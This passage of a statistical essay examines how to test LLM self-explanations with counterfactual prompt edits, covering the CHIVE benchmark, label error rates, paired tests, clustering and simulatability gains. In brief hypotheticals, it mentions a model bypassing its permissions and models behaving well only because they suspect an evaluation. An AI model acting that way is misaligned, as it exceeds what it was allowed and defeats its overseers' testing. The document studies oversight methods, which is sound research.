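The two labels are also not equally well supported. If the rate falls from 22 of 30 runs to 7 of 30, exactly 50 points, the usual 95% interval for the fall is 28 to 72 points, which very nearly excludes shifts below 30. If it falls from 17 of 30 to 13 of 30, the claim is labeled false, but the interval is −12 to +38 and the true fall could easily be more than 30 points. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a stricter rule in one test of whether an irrelevant note in the prompt moves a model's numerical estimates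 above or below their usual median. It labels a note as having no effect only if an equivalence test places the share of estimates above the median between 35% and 65%. It excludes notes that produce neither this result nor a highly significant shift.

### Error rates at 10 and 30 runs

Exact error rates are easy to calculate when the two behavior rates add up to 100%, as in a fall from 65% to 35%. A yes on the original prompt and a no on the edited one then each have a 65% chance per run, so with n runs on each prompt, the total number of these answers follows a binomial distribution with 2n trials. If the edit has no effect and the behavior rate is 50%, the total is distributed like the number of heads in 2n fair coin tosses. With 10 runs on each prompt, a measured shift of at least 50 points in either direction corresponds to at least 15 or at most 5 heads in 20 tosses, which has a probability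 of 4.1%.

The table gives the chance of each label, assuming independent runs and a classifier that makes no mistakes.

| True rates | Runs on each prompt | Labeled true | Labeled false | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 10 | 4.1% | 50% | 46% |
| 50%, then 50% | 30 | 0.01% | 75% | 25% |
| 60%, then 40% | 10 | 13% | 35% | 53% |
| 60%, then 40% | 30 | 1.1% | 34% | 65% |
| 65%, then 35% | 10 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
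| 65%, then 35% | 30 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| 75%, then 25% | 10 | 62% | 4.0% | 34% |
| 75%, then 25% | 30 | 57% | 0.15% | 43% |

A shift of exactly 30 points meets the claim's threshold, so labeling the claim false is a false refutation. At 30 runs this happens 11% of the time. A shift of 29 points would have almost the same chance of each label but falls below the threshold, so the roughly 7% of cases labeled true would be false confirmations. No choice of cutoffs can prevent errors this close to the threshold, but at 30 runs the gap between the cutoffs discards most of these cases.

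At 30 runs, an edit with no effect will very rarely be confirmed by chance. The 1,408 Gemma investigations contain roughly 14,000 to 21,000 edits. Even if none of them had any effect and every behavior had a rate of 50%, we would expect only two or three measured shifts of 50 points or more.

The training data, by contrast, come from 10 runs per prompt. Karvonen and colleagues define the training claims the same way as the evaluation claims and put them in the same template. The appendix on training lists no separate cutoffs, so the limits of 50 and 15 points presumably apply there too. They state that they used these limits with 10 runs in one of their other tests, which uses hints.

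Suppose half of the edits have no effect on a behavior that occurs 50% of the time, and the other half reduce a behavior's rate from 75% to 25%. With 10 runs, about 6% of the claims labeled true and 7% of those labeled false would be mislabeled. With 30 runs, both figures would be 0.2% or less. If an investigator uses 10 runs and tries eight edits that have no effect on a behavior with a 50% rate, at least one edit will show a 50-point shift about 21% of the time.

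A few percent of wrong labels may be acceptable for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of these claims to predict how edits would change its own behavior. On evaluation claims measured with 30 runs, the trained model did as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. Noisy labels are much harder to accept when a single label decides whether someone's explanation was right.

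*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also ran CHIVE with 10 runs per prompt but largely avoided the problem of cutoffs by training a model to predict the behavior rate itself. If the behavior occurs in k of 10 runs after the edit, the target is

y = (k + ½)/11,

and a prediction p earns a reward of 1 − (p − y)². The best prediction under this rule is the average value of y, so chance errors in individual targets tend to cancel out over many examples. The added ½ pulls the targets slightly toward 50%. A behavior that never occurs, for instance, gets a target of 4.5%. Moderate shifts can stay in the data, and only 1,753 of about 5,000 edits had to meet a cutoff, which was a change of at least 50 or at most 10 points.

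### One baseline for every edit

The calculations above assume that the original runs are an ordinary random sample. In CHIVE they are the same runs in which Opus found the behavior, so the measured baseline rate can be too high, and regression to the mean can look like an effect of the edit. For example, a behavior with a true rate of 20% will reach the required 30% in about 13% of batches of 30 runs, and its measured rate in those batches will average 33%. With batches of 10 runs, it will reach 30% in 32% of batches, and its measured rate in those will average 35%. An edit that does nothing will then appear to lower the rate by 13 to 15 points on average.

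That is far short of 50 points, so this kind of selection alone will rarely produce a true label. More often, it will make edits with no effect exceed the 15-point limit, and they will be discarded. The bias should be smaller for behaviors that occur in most runs, because those behaviors would have qualified anyway.

CHIVE also compares every edit with the same baseline, so an unusually high baseline can produce several false causes that appear to support one another. Suppose a behavior with a true rate of 50% occurs in 8 of the 10 baseline runs. Each edit without an effect then has a 17% chance of showing a fall of 50 points or more. A baseline this high occurs about 5% of the time. With 30 runs, a baseline of 80% or more occurs only 0.07% of the time, and even then each edit without an effect has just a 2% chance of being labeled true.

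Karvonen and colleagues used a check that catches some of these errors. For the evaluation set, they gave each claim's description of the edit to an agent, which made the edit again and ran the target model on the edited prompt. Between 87% and 90% of claims passed, depending on the target model and the source of the prompts. A claim that resulted from chance variation in the replies to the edited prompt would usually fail this check. The paper does not say whether the agent also reran the original prompt. If it didn't, a claim whose baseline was inflated by chance could still pass.

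Chance probably explains only a minority of the failures. If the agent counted a shift of 30 points or more as a success, a real drop from 75% to 25% would miss that threshold only 3% of the time with 30 runs. The descriptions are a more likely cause, because an instruction such as "change the athlete to a musician" leaves the exact wording open, and some behaviors depend on the wording. The researchers wanted to remove those cases.

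The Gemma set had equal numbers of claims labeled true and false before this check and another that removed edits which changed several things at once. Together, the two checks removed about 17% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, leaving 682 true and 612 false. The higher removal rate for false claims fits with the weaker evidence behind their labels, although the removals may have had other causes.

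A new batch of original runs after screening would remove the selection bias. An investigation with 10 to 15 edits already uses 330 to 480 runs, so another 30 would add only 6% to 9%. Making the baseline larger than the other batches would also help, since every comparison depends on it. For a fixed total number of runs, the estimates are most precise when the baseline has √m times as many runs as each of the m edits. With 12 edits and about 390 runs, that means 87 runs for the baseline and 25 for each edit, which cuts the variance of each estimated shift by 23% compared with 30 runs in every batch.

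### What an investigation costs

An investigation with 30 runs per prompt costs about $1.90 in fees for Opus, compared with about $0.90 for one with 10.

| | 30 runs per prompt | 10 runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Investigation | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Verification | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.91 | $0.93 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the number of ratings, not the number of runs. Verification costs five times as much in the first column because the researchers used five ratings instead of one, which they now think was probably unnecessary. With a single rating, the 30-run version would cost about $1.30.

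These figures cover only the cost of Opus. They exclude the Sonnet classifier and the target model, which the researchers ran on their own servers. Both excluded costs rise with the number of runs. Including the baseline, an investigation uses 330 to 480 replies in the evaluation version and 60 to 90 in the training version. The extra replies cost little for a small open model, but for an expensive model that reasons at length, they could easily cost more than the investigator.

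### Do interpretability tools help predict the result?

Karvonen and colleagues used the 1,294 Gemma claims that passed all their checks to evaluate *interpretability tools*, which are meant to reveal what happens inside a model. Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also query a tool up to five times. These tools read Gemma's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels.

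The researchers scored the predictions by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Opus scored 0.814 without tools. Across 13 combinations of tool and settings, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and the 95% interval for every change included zero.

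The paper does not report the widths of these intervals, which we need to work out how large an improvement the data rule out. In two similar comparisons, on sets of 1,497 and 1,076 claims, the intervals were about ±0.02. Adding 0.02 to the most favorable result gives an upper limit of about +0.025. Even if we ignore that both conditions used the same claims, the standard formula for the error of an AUROC gives a limit below +0.04. Opus without tools was 0.186 short of a perfect score, so the best tool probably closed no more than about an eighth of that gap, and at most a fifth.

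Noisy labels can't explain the lack of improvement. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and half of the claims are true, any difference in AUROC is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 7% of labels wrong, as in the example with 10 runs, a real improvement of 0.05 would appear as 0.043. With 30 runs and the gap between 15 and 50 points, it would barely shrink.

GPT-5.5 did no better with tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The result also held for all 4,433 claims before filtering. But those claims have the same gap between large effects and small or absent ones, so the experiment shows only that the tools did not help the models tell these two groups apart. The tools might do better or worse on moderate effects and rare behaviors.

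The tools did change some predictions. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims.

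Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. For example, if a tool indicates that a model thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the results, coauthor Samuel Marks calls the experiment a fair test that lowered his confidence in the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where researchers can't easily run a test by editing the prompt. For example, it is hard to test whether a model behaves well because it suspects an evaluation, since a realistic scenario with an opportunity for serious harm is hard to write. CHIVE can't show whether he is right because it includes only behaviors that testers can investigate with edits.

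Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to improve one of these tools. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they checked whether removing the square changed its answer, and whether the tool's description revealed this influence. Their improved tool did better on most other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions, and cite the CHIVE result in support.

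Label noise could also limit scores on this test. If the check compares single sampled answers and 15% of the resulting labels are wrong, even a perfect tool would score only 0.85 on a balanced set.

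## Averages over many questions, and errors that more runs do not remove

A tester may want to know whether a model shortlisted one particular applicant because of a nursing certificate, or whether the reasons the model gives are usually right. The second question is about an average, and a tester can often answer it by running each prompt once, provided there are enough different questions. One run per prompt is rarely enough to establish the reason for any individual decision.

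### One run on each prompt, many questions

Suppose 1,000 applicants have nursing certificates, and removing the certificate from the file lowers every applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 55% to 45%. The tester runs the model once on each original file and once on each edited file. The results will look roughly like this.

| | Edited file: yes | Edited file: no |
|---|---|---|
| Original file: yes | 250 | 300 |
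| Original file: no | 200 | 250 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 500 pairs in which the answers differ. If the edit had no effect on average, flips in the two directions would be equally likely. With b flips in the predicted direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which is 100²/500, or 20. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a value of 20 less than once in 100,000 tests. The estimated average fall is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14.

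The table doesn't show which of the 300 applicants lost their place because of the certificate. The results would look the same if the certificate had affected every applicant's chances or if it had decided the outcome for 100 applicants and had no effect on the other 900. The model's reason would be partly right for everyone in the first case, but completely right for 100 applicants and wrong for the rest in the second.

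*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. If compression does no harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 20 flips, a one-sided test gives a significant result only if at least 15 are for the worse. In one experiment, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the test gave a p-value of 0.000017. Treating the two accuracies as independent would typically have overstated the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

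Pairing helps that much because the same questions are easy or hard for both versions of the model. In the hiring example it doesn't help at all, because every applicant has the same behavior rate. It would help if some applicants were nearly certain to be shortlisted and others nearly certain to be rejected.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because these questions use up runs and add no information about direction. A tester measuring the average shift has to include the dropped questions too, because the remaining ones will show a larger shift than the full set.

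McNemar's test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If removing the certificate lowers the rate from 65% to 35% for half the applicants and raises it from 35% to 65% for the other half, flips in both directions will be equally common. The average shift is zero, although every applicant's rate shifts by 30 points.

Two runs on each prompt are enough to reveal this. The tester scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, subtracts the first edited run from the first original run, does the same with the second runs, and multiplies the two differences. Because the runs are independent, the expected product is the square of the shift, so it is positive in both groups. With 1,000 applicants, the average product would be about 0.09, with a standard error of 0.017. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, or 30 points, so the tester learns that the certificate matters, but not which applicants it helps.

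### More questions or more runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the noise in a model's average score into two parts. Questions differ from one another, and answers to the same question vary from run to run. Miller's formula for comparing two models also works for comparing two prompts. With n questions and K runs of each version, the variance of the average shift is

(ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / n,

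where ω² is the variance of the true shifts between questions, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances within a question, on the original and the edited prompt. More runs reduce only the last two terms, while more questions reduce all three.

Suppose the true shifts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions, so ω² is 0.04, and that σ₀² and σ₁² are both 0.15. A tester with 1,000 runs of each version could divide them among questions in several ways.

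| Questions | Runs of each version | Standard error, average shift | Standard error, shift for one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8 points | 55 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points | 1.7 points |

A tester estimating an average should use as many questions as possible, but a tester judging a single rationale should use all the runs on the question it answers.

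Extra runs are useful for an average when questions are scarce. If the employer has only 100 files, going from one run of each version to ten lowers the standard error from 5.8 to 2.6 points. Going from ten to a hundred lowers it only to 2.1, and no number of runs can take it below 2.0, so reducing it further requires more files. But if the employer cares only about those 100 applicants, the differences between them are not a source of error, and ten runs give a standard error of 1.7 points.

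Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise in comparisons between models. On 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers each, the standard error from varying answers was about twice that from the choice of questions, so enough runs per question would cut the total standard error by more than half. On 164 programming problems, a difference between two models has to be about 12 points to be significant if the tester runs each problem once and doesn't pair the two models' results by problem. Pairing them lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

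Wang's data all concern whether answers are correct, so the ratio may differ for rationales. A certificate could be decisive for one applicant and irrelevant for the next, which would increase the differences between questions.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem, because it moves the noise into variation between questions, which extra runs cannot reduce. In one of Wang's comparisons, varying answers caused most of the noise at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller gives an example in which the rates of correct answers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, every rate becomes 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

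### Several edits of the same question

Testers often make many edits to each question, but the results are not independent. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted words into questions and checked whether models' explanations mentioned the words that changed their answers. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. Qwen2.5-72B assigned almost all its probability to the answer that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. After the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave a probability of 94% that the text implied he was outdoors, and its explanation did not mention the word.

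If a model is nearly undecided about a question, many different words will change its answer, and if it is certain, almost none will. Edits of one question also share the same original answer, so an unusual answer affects all of them. Suppose a tester makes 20 edits to each of 1,000 questions. If the results within a question have a correlation of ρ, the 20,000 edits are worth only

20,000 / (1 + 19ρ)

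independent ones. That is about 6,900 if ρ is 0.1, and 1,900 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case the correct confidence interval is more than three times as wide as one that treats all the edits as independent.

The tester can get a correct interval by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, keeping all the edits of each question together, and recalculating the average each time. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error of an Anthropic model's score 3.05 times as large. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

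The choice of edits can also change the score. Siegel and colleagues studied a simplified correlational counterfactual test that records only whether the answer flipped, not how far its probability moved. Over many edits, the simplified score predicted 92% of the variation in the original measure, so ignoring the size of the probability change matters much less for an average than for a single edit.

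Both versions of the score depend on how often the edits change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60% of the inserted words that change its answer and 30% of those that do not. The simplified score is 0.30 if half the inserted words change the answer, but 0.14 if 5% do. Testing more edits of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not remove this dependence. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose a score that doesn't depend on this proportion. Across 75 models, scores on all their measures improved with model size within each family.

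### How much explanations help with prediction

Averages over many questions can also measure how much explanations help someone predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues turned six datasets of real records, covering patients, employees and others, into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They paired each question with an altered version, which was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Five predictor models saw the original question and the model's answer, then guessed its answer to the altered question with and without its explanation.

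If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the *simulatability gain* is A₁ − A₀. The normalized gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. The table gives results for four of the 18 models, with 95% intervals.

| Model | A₀ | A₁ | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 (3.1 to 4.5) | 11.0% (9.1 to 13.0) |
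| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 (9.6 to 10.9) | 35.6% (33.5 to 37.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 (10.1 to 11.7) | 36.5% (34.3 to 39.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 (6.6 to 8.2) | 28.4% (25.6 to 30.8) |

The gain was positive for every model, and the intervals are narrow because each average covers 7,000 pairs of questions. But the normalized gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall normalized gain of 33.7%, yet on the moral dilemmas its explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%, interval −44.9 to −17.4).

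Part of the gain has little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen models, the normalized gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and the largest fall in any family was 4.3 points. Another model's explanation therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, probably because models use similar criteria for these questions. The remaining difference was statistically significant in all five families, which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

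The gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the answer to change, and explanations corrected much of this bias. The predictor that did worst without explanations gained 11.9 points from them, while the one that did best gained 4.8. A model's explanations can therefore appear less useful just because the tester chose a better predictor.

### The limit on predicting a single run

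Suppose a model answers yes to an altered question with probability p. A predictor that guesses yes will be right with probability p, and one that guesses no will be right with probability 1 − p. A predictor that guesses yes with probability q will be right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

which always lies between those two values. No predictor of a single run can therefore be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. If the model says yes 70% of the time, even someone who knows this exactly will be wrong about 30% of runs.

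The highest possible accuracy is the average of this limit over all questions. Mayne and colleagues calculated ceilings on normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it, which correspond to accuracies of about 94% and 97%. Qwen could average 94% by giving its usual answer 94% of the time on every question, or by answering at random on about 13% of the questions and never varying on the others.

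Chance also affects the cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, in which all five predictors are wrong after reading the explanation. These made up 7.4% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 6.2% for gemma-3-27B-it. Qwen gives an answer other than its most common one in about 6% of runs, and Gemma in about 3%. If the predictors all expected the usual answer in those runs, most of Qwen's misleading cases and nearly half of Gemma's could be due to chance. The true shares are probably smaller, since the predictors would also have made other mistakes.

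In one experiment, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which looks like a serious contradiction. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The experiment had only one run of each version, so it does not show how often either model would contradict itself.

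Estimating the ceiling takes many runs per question. If a model answers yes or no at random and the tester runs it ten times, the more common answer will make up 62% of the runs on average, so the estimated ceiling will be too high. The tester can avoid the ceiling by asking for a prediction of how often the model will answer yes and comparing it with the share of yes answers in many runs. An explanation could help by stating how uncertain the model is, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

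### Mistakes in scoring the replies

A tester who runs a model thousands of times usually relies on another model to decide whether each reply shows the behavior. *Sensitivity* is the share of replies with the behavior that the scoring model detects. *Specificity* is the share of replies without it that the scoring model correctly rejects. If the true behavior rate is p, the measured rate is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p).

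The measured shift is therefore the true shift multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 90%, a fall from 70% to 50% will appear as a fall from 66% to 50%, which is 16 points instead of 20. More runs will make the measurement more precise but won't correct this error. With a 10-point threshold and enough runs, a true reason with a 12-point effect would always fail the test, because its measured effect would be 9.6 points. Distinguishing the smaller shift from zero also takes more runs, 146 on each prompt instead of 91.

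Scoring errors distort estimates more when a behavior is rare. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of replies, a scoring model with 90% sensitivity and specificity will flag 11.6% of replies, most of them harmless.

The tester can estimate both error rates by labeling a sample of replies by hand, then divide the measured shift by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This correction assumes that the scoring model makes the same errors on both prompts. Suppose the tested model shortlists the applicant half the time with or without the certificate, but the scoring model sometimes counts praise for the certificate as approval of the applicant. If it wrongly counts 20% of rejections as approvals on the original prompt and 5% on the edited one, the tester will measure a fall of 7.5 percentage points even though the true approval rate has not changed. The hand-labeled sample should therefore include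 replies to both prompts, and labelers should not know which prompt each reply came from.

### One intended edit, many wordings

A tester who wants to "remove the certificate" could, for example, delete the line, replace it with another qualification or state that the applicant has no certificate. Even changes that preserve the meaning can affect a model's answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that small models changed their answers to science questions when the options were paraphrased. In one case, a model chose the correct answer only after "charge of -3" was changed to "negative three charge".

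Suppose different wordings of the certificate edit give true shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 1,000 runs on each prompt and a single wording, the sampling error is about 2 points, but the total error in estimating the effect of the intended edit is about 10. Dividing the 1,000 edited runs among ten wordings reduces the total error to just under 4 points. Wording is a likely reason for many of the failures in CHIVE, where an agent remade each edit from its description and repeated the test.

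Wording seems to matter less for averages, at least in some tests. Mayne and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B three versions of their prompts on three datasets, for example asking it to answer as a physician or as a cardiologist. The normalized gains were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with overlapping intervals.

The kind of alteration matters more. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of altering factual questions, such as replacing a term with a related one or changing "all" to "some". For a weaker predictor, replacing a term gave the largest gain from explanations in four of six settings. For a stronger one, changing the quantity was among the best methods. Adding background facts to the question improved the stronger predictor's unaided predictions so much that explanations could add little.

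In the same study, Hong and Roth found that explanations written after the answer were at least as useful on average as chains of thought. Their other 2026 paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reported a large advantage for chains of thought in three small open models. Hong and Roth tested different models in the two papers, so neither result is a reliable guide to explanations in general.

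### Unrelated edits as controls

Control edits, such as deleting unrelated lines of similar length, help the tester set the effect threshold and estimate how much of a shift is specific to the cited reason. Suppose removing the certificate lowers the shortlisting rate from 70% to 50%, while removing other lines of the same length lowers it to 62% on average. Then only 12 of the 20 percentage points are specific to the certificate. Detecting the difference between 50% and 62% with 80% power takes about 265 runs on each of the two edited prompts, nearly three times as many as detecting the difference between 50% and 70%.

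The tester should delete several other lines as controls, one at a time, because a single control line may happen to matter. If lines were interchangeable, deleting the certificate would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing a larger fall than any of 19 other deletions.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, apply the same idea to a different kind of explanation, a list of the words that mattered most to a model. One method ranks words by how much attention the model pays to them, and another by how sensitive the model's score is to small changes in their internal representation (the gradient method). The researchers keep the top 20% of the text, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

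(score with selected words − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text).

They repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

In Basu and Chakraborty's main example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the probability is 72%, and with no text it is 50%, so the two words preserve 79% of the prediction. They beat 46 of the 50 random selections, a win rate of 92%, and Basu and Chakraborty describe this as strong faithfulness. The other four selections did as well or better, which gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 10%, so the result for this one sentence is not significant at the 5% level.

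The averages are more precise because each dataset has 500 examples. The researchers tested seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks with both ranking methods. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, which they call anti-faithful. The term overstates the problem, since only two of the 18 were below 40% and two were above 49%. Still, the random controls were needed to show that some of the explanations were no better than arbitrary words.

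Even with controls, the results depended on the editing method. In addition to deleting the unselected words, the researchers tried replacing them with text from other examples. For Llama 3.2's attention rankings on a task about whether one sentence implies another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Llama's gap was extreme compared with the median of 1.7 points across the 21 comparisons of attention rankings on short texts. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

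The method of these experiments carries over to written rationales, but the numbers do not, because the experiments tested word rankings in small models. A tester can delete the certificate in one version of the file and replace it with a neutral line in another, with matching control edits for each. If the verdicts differ, the rationale may be true of one kind of edit and false of the other, and more runs will not resolve the disagreement.
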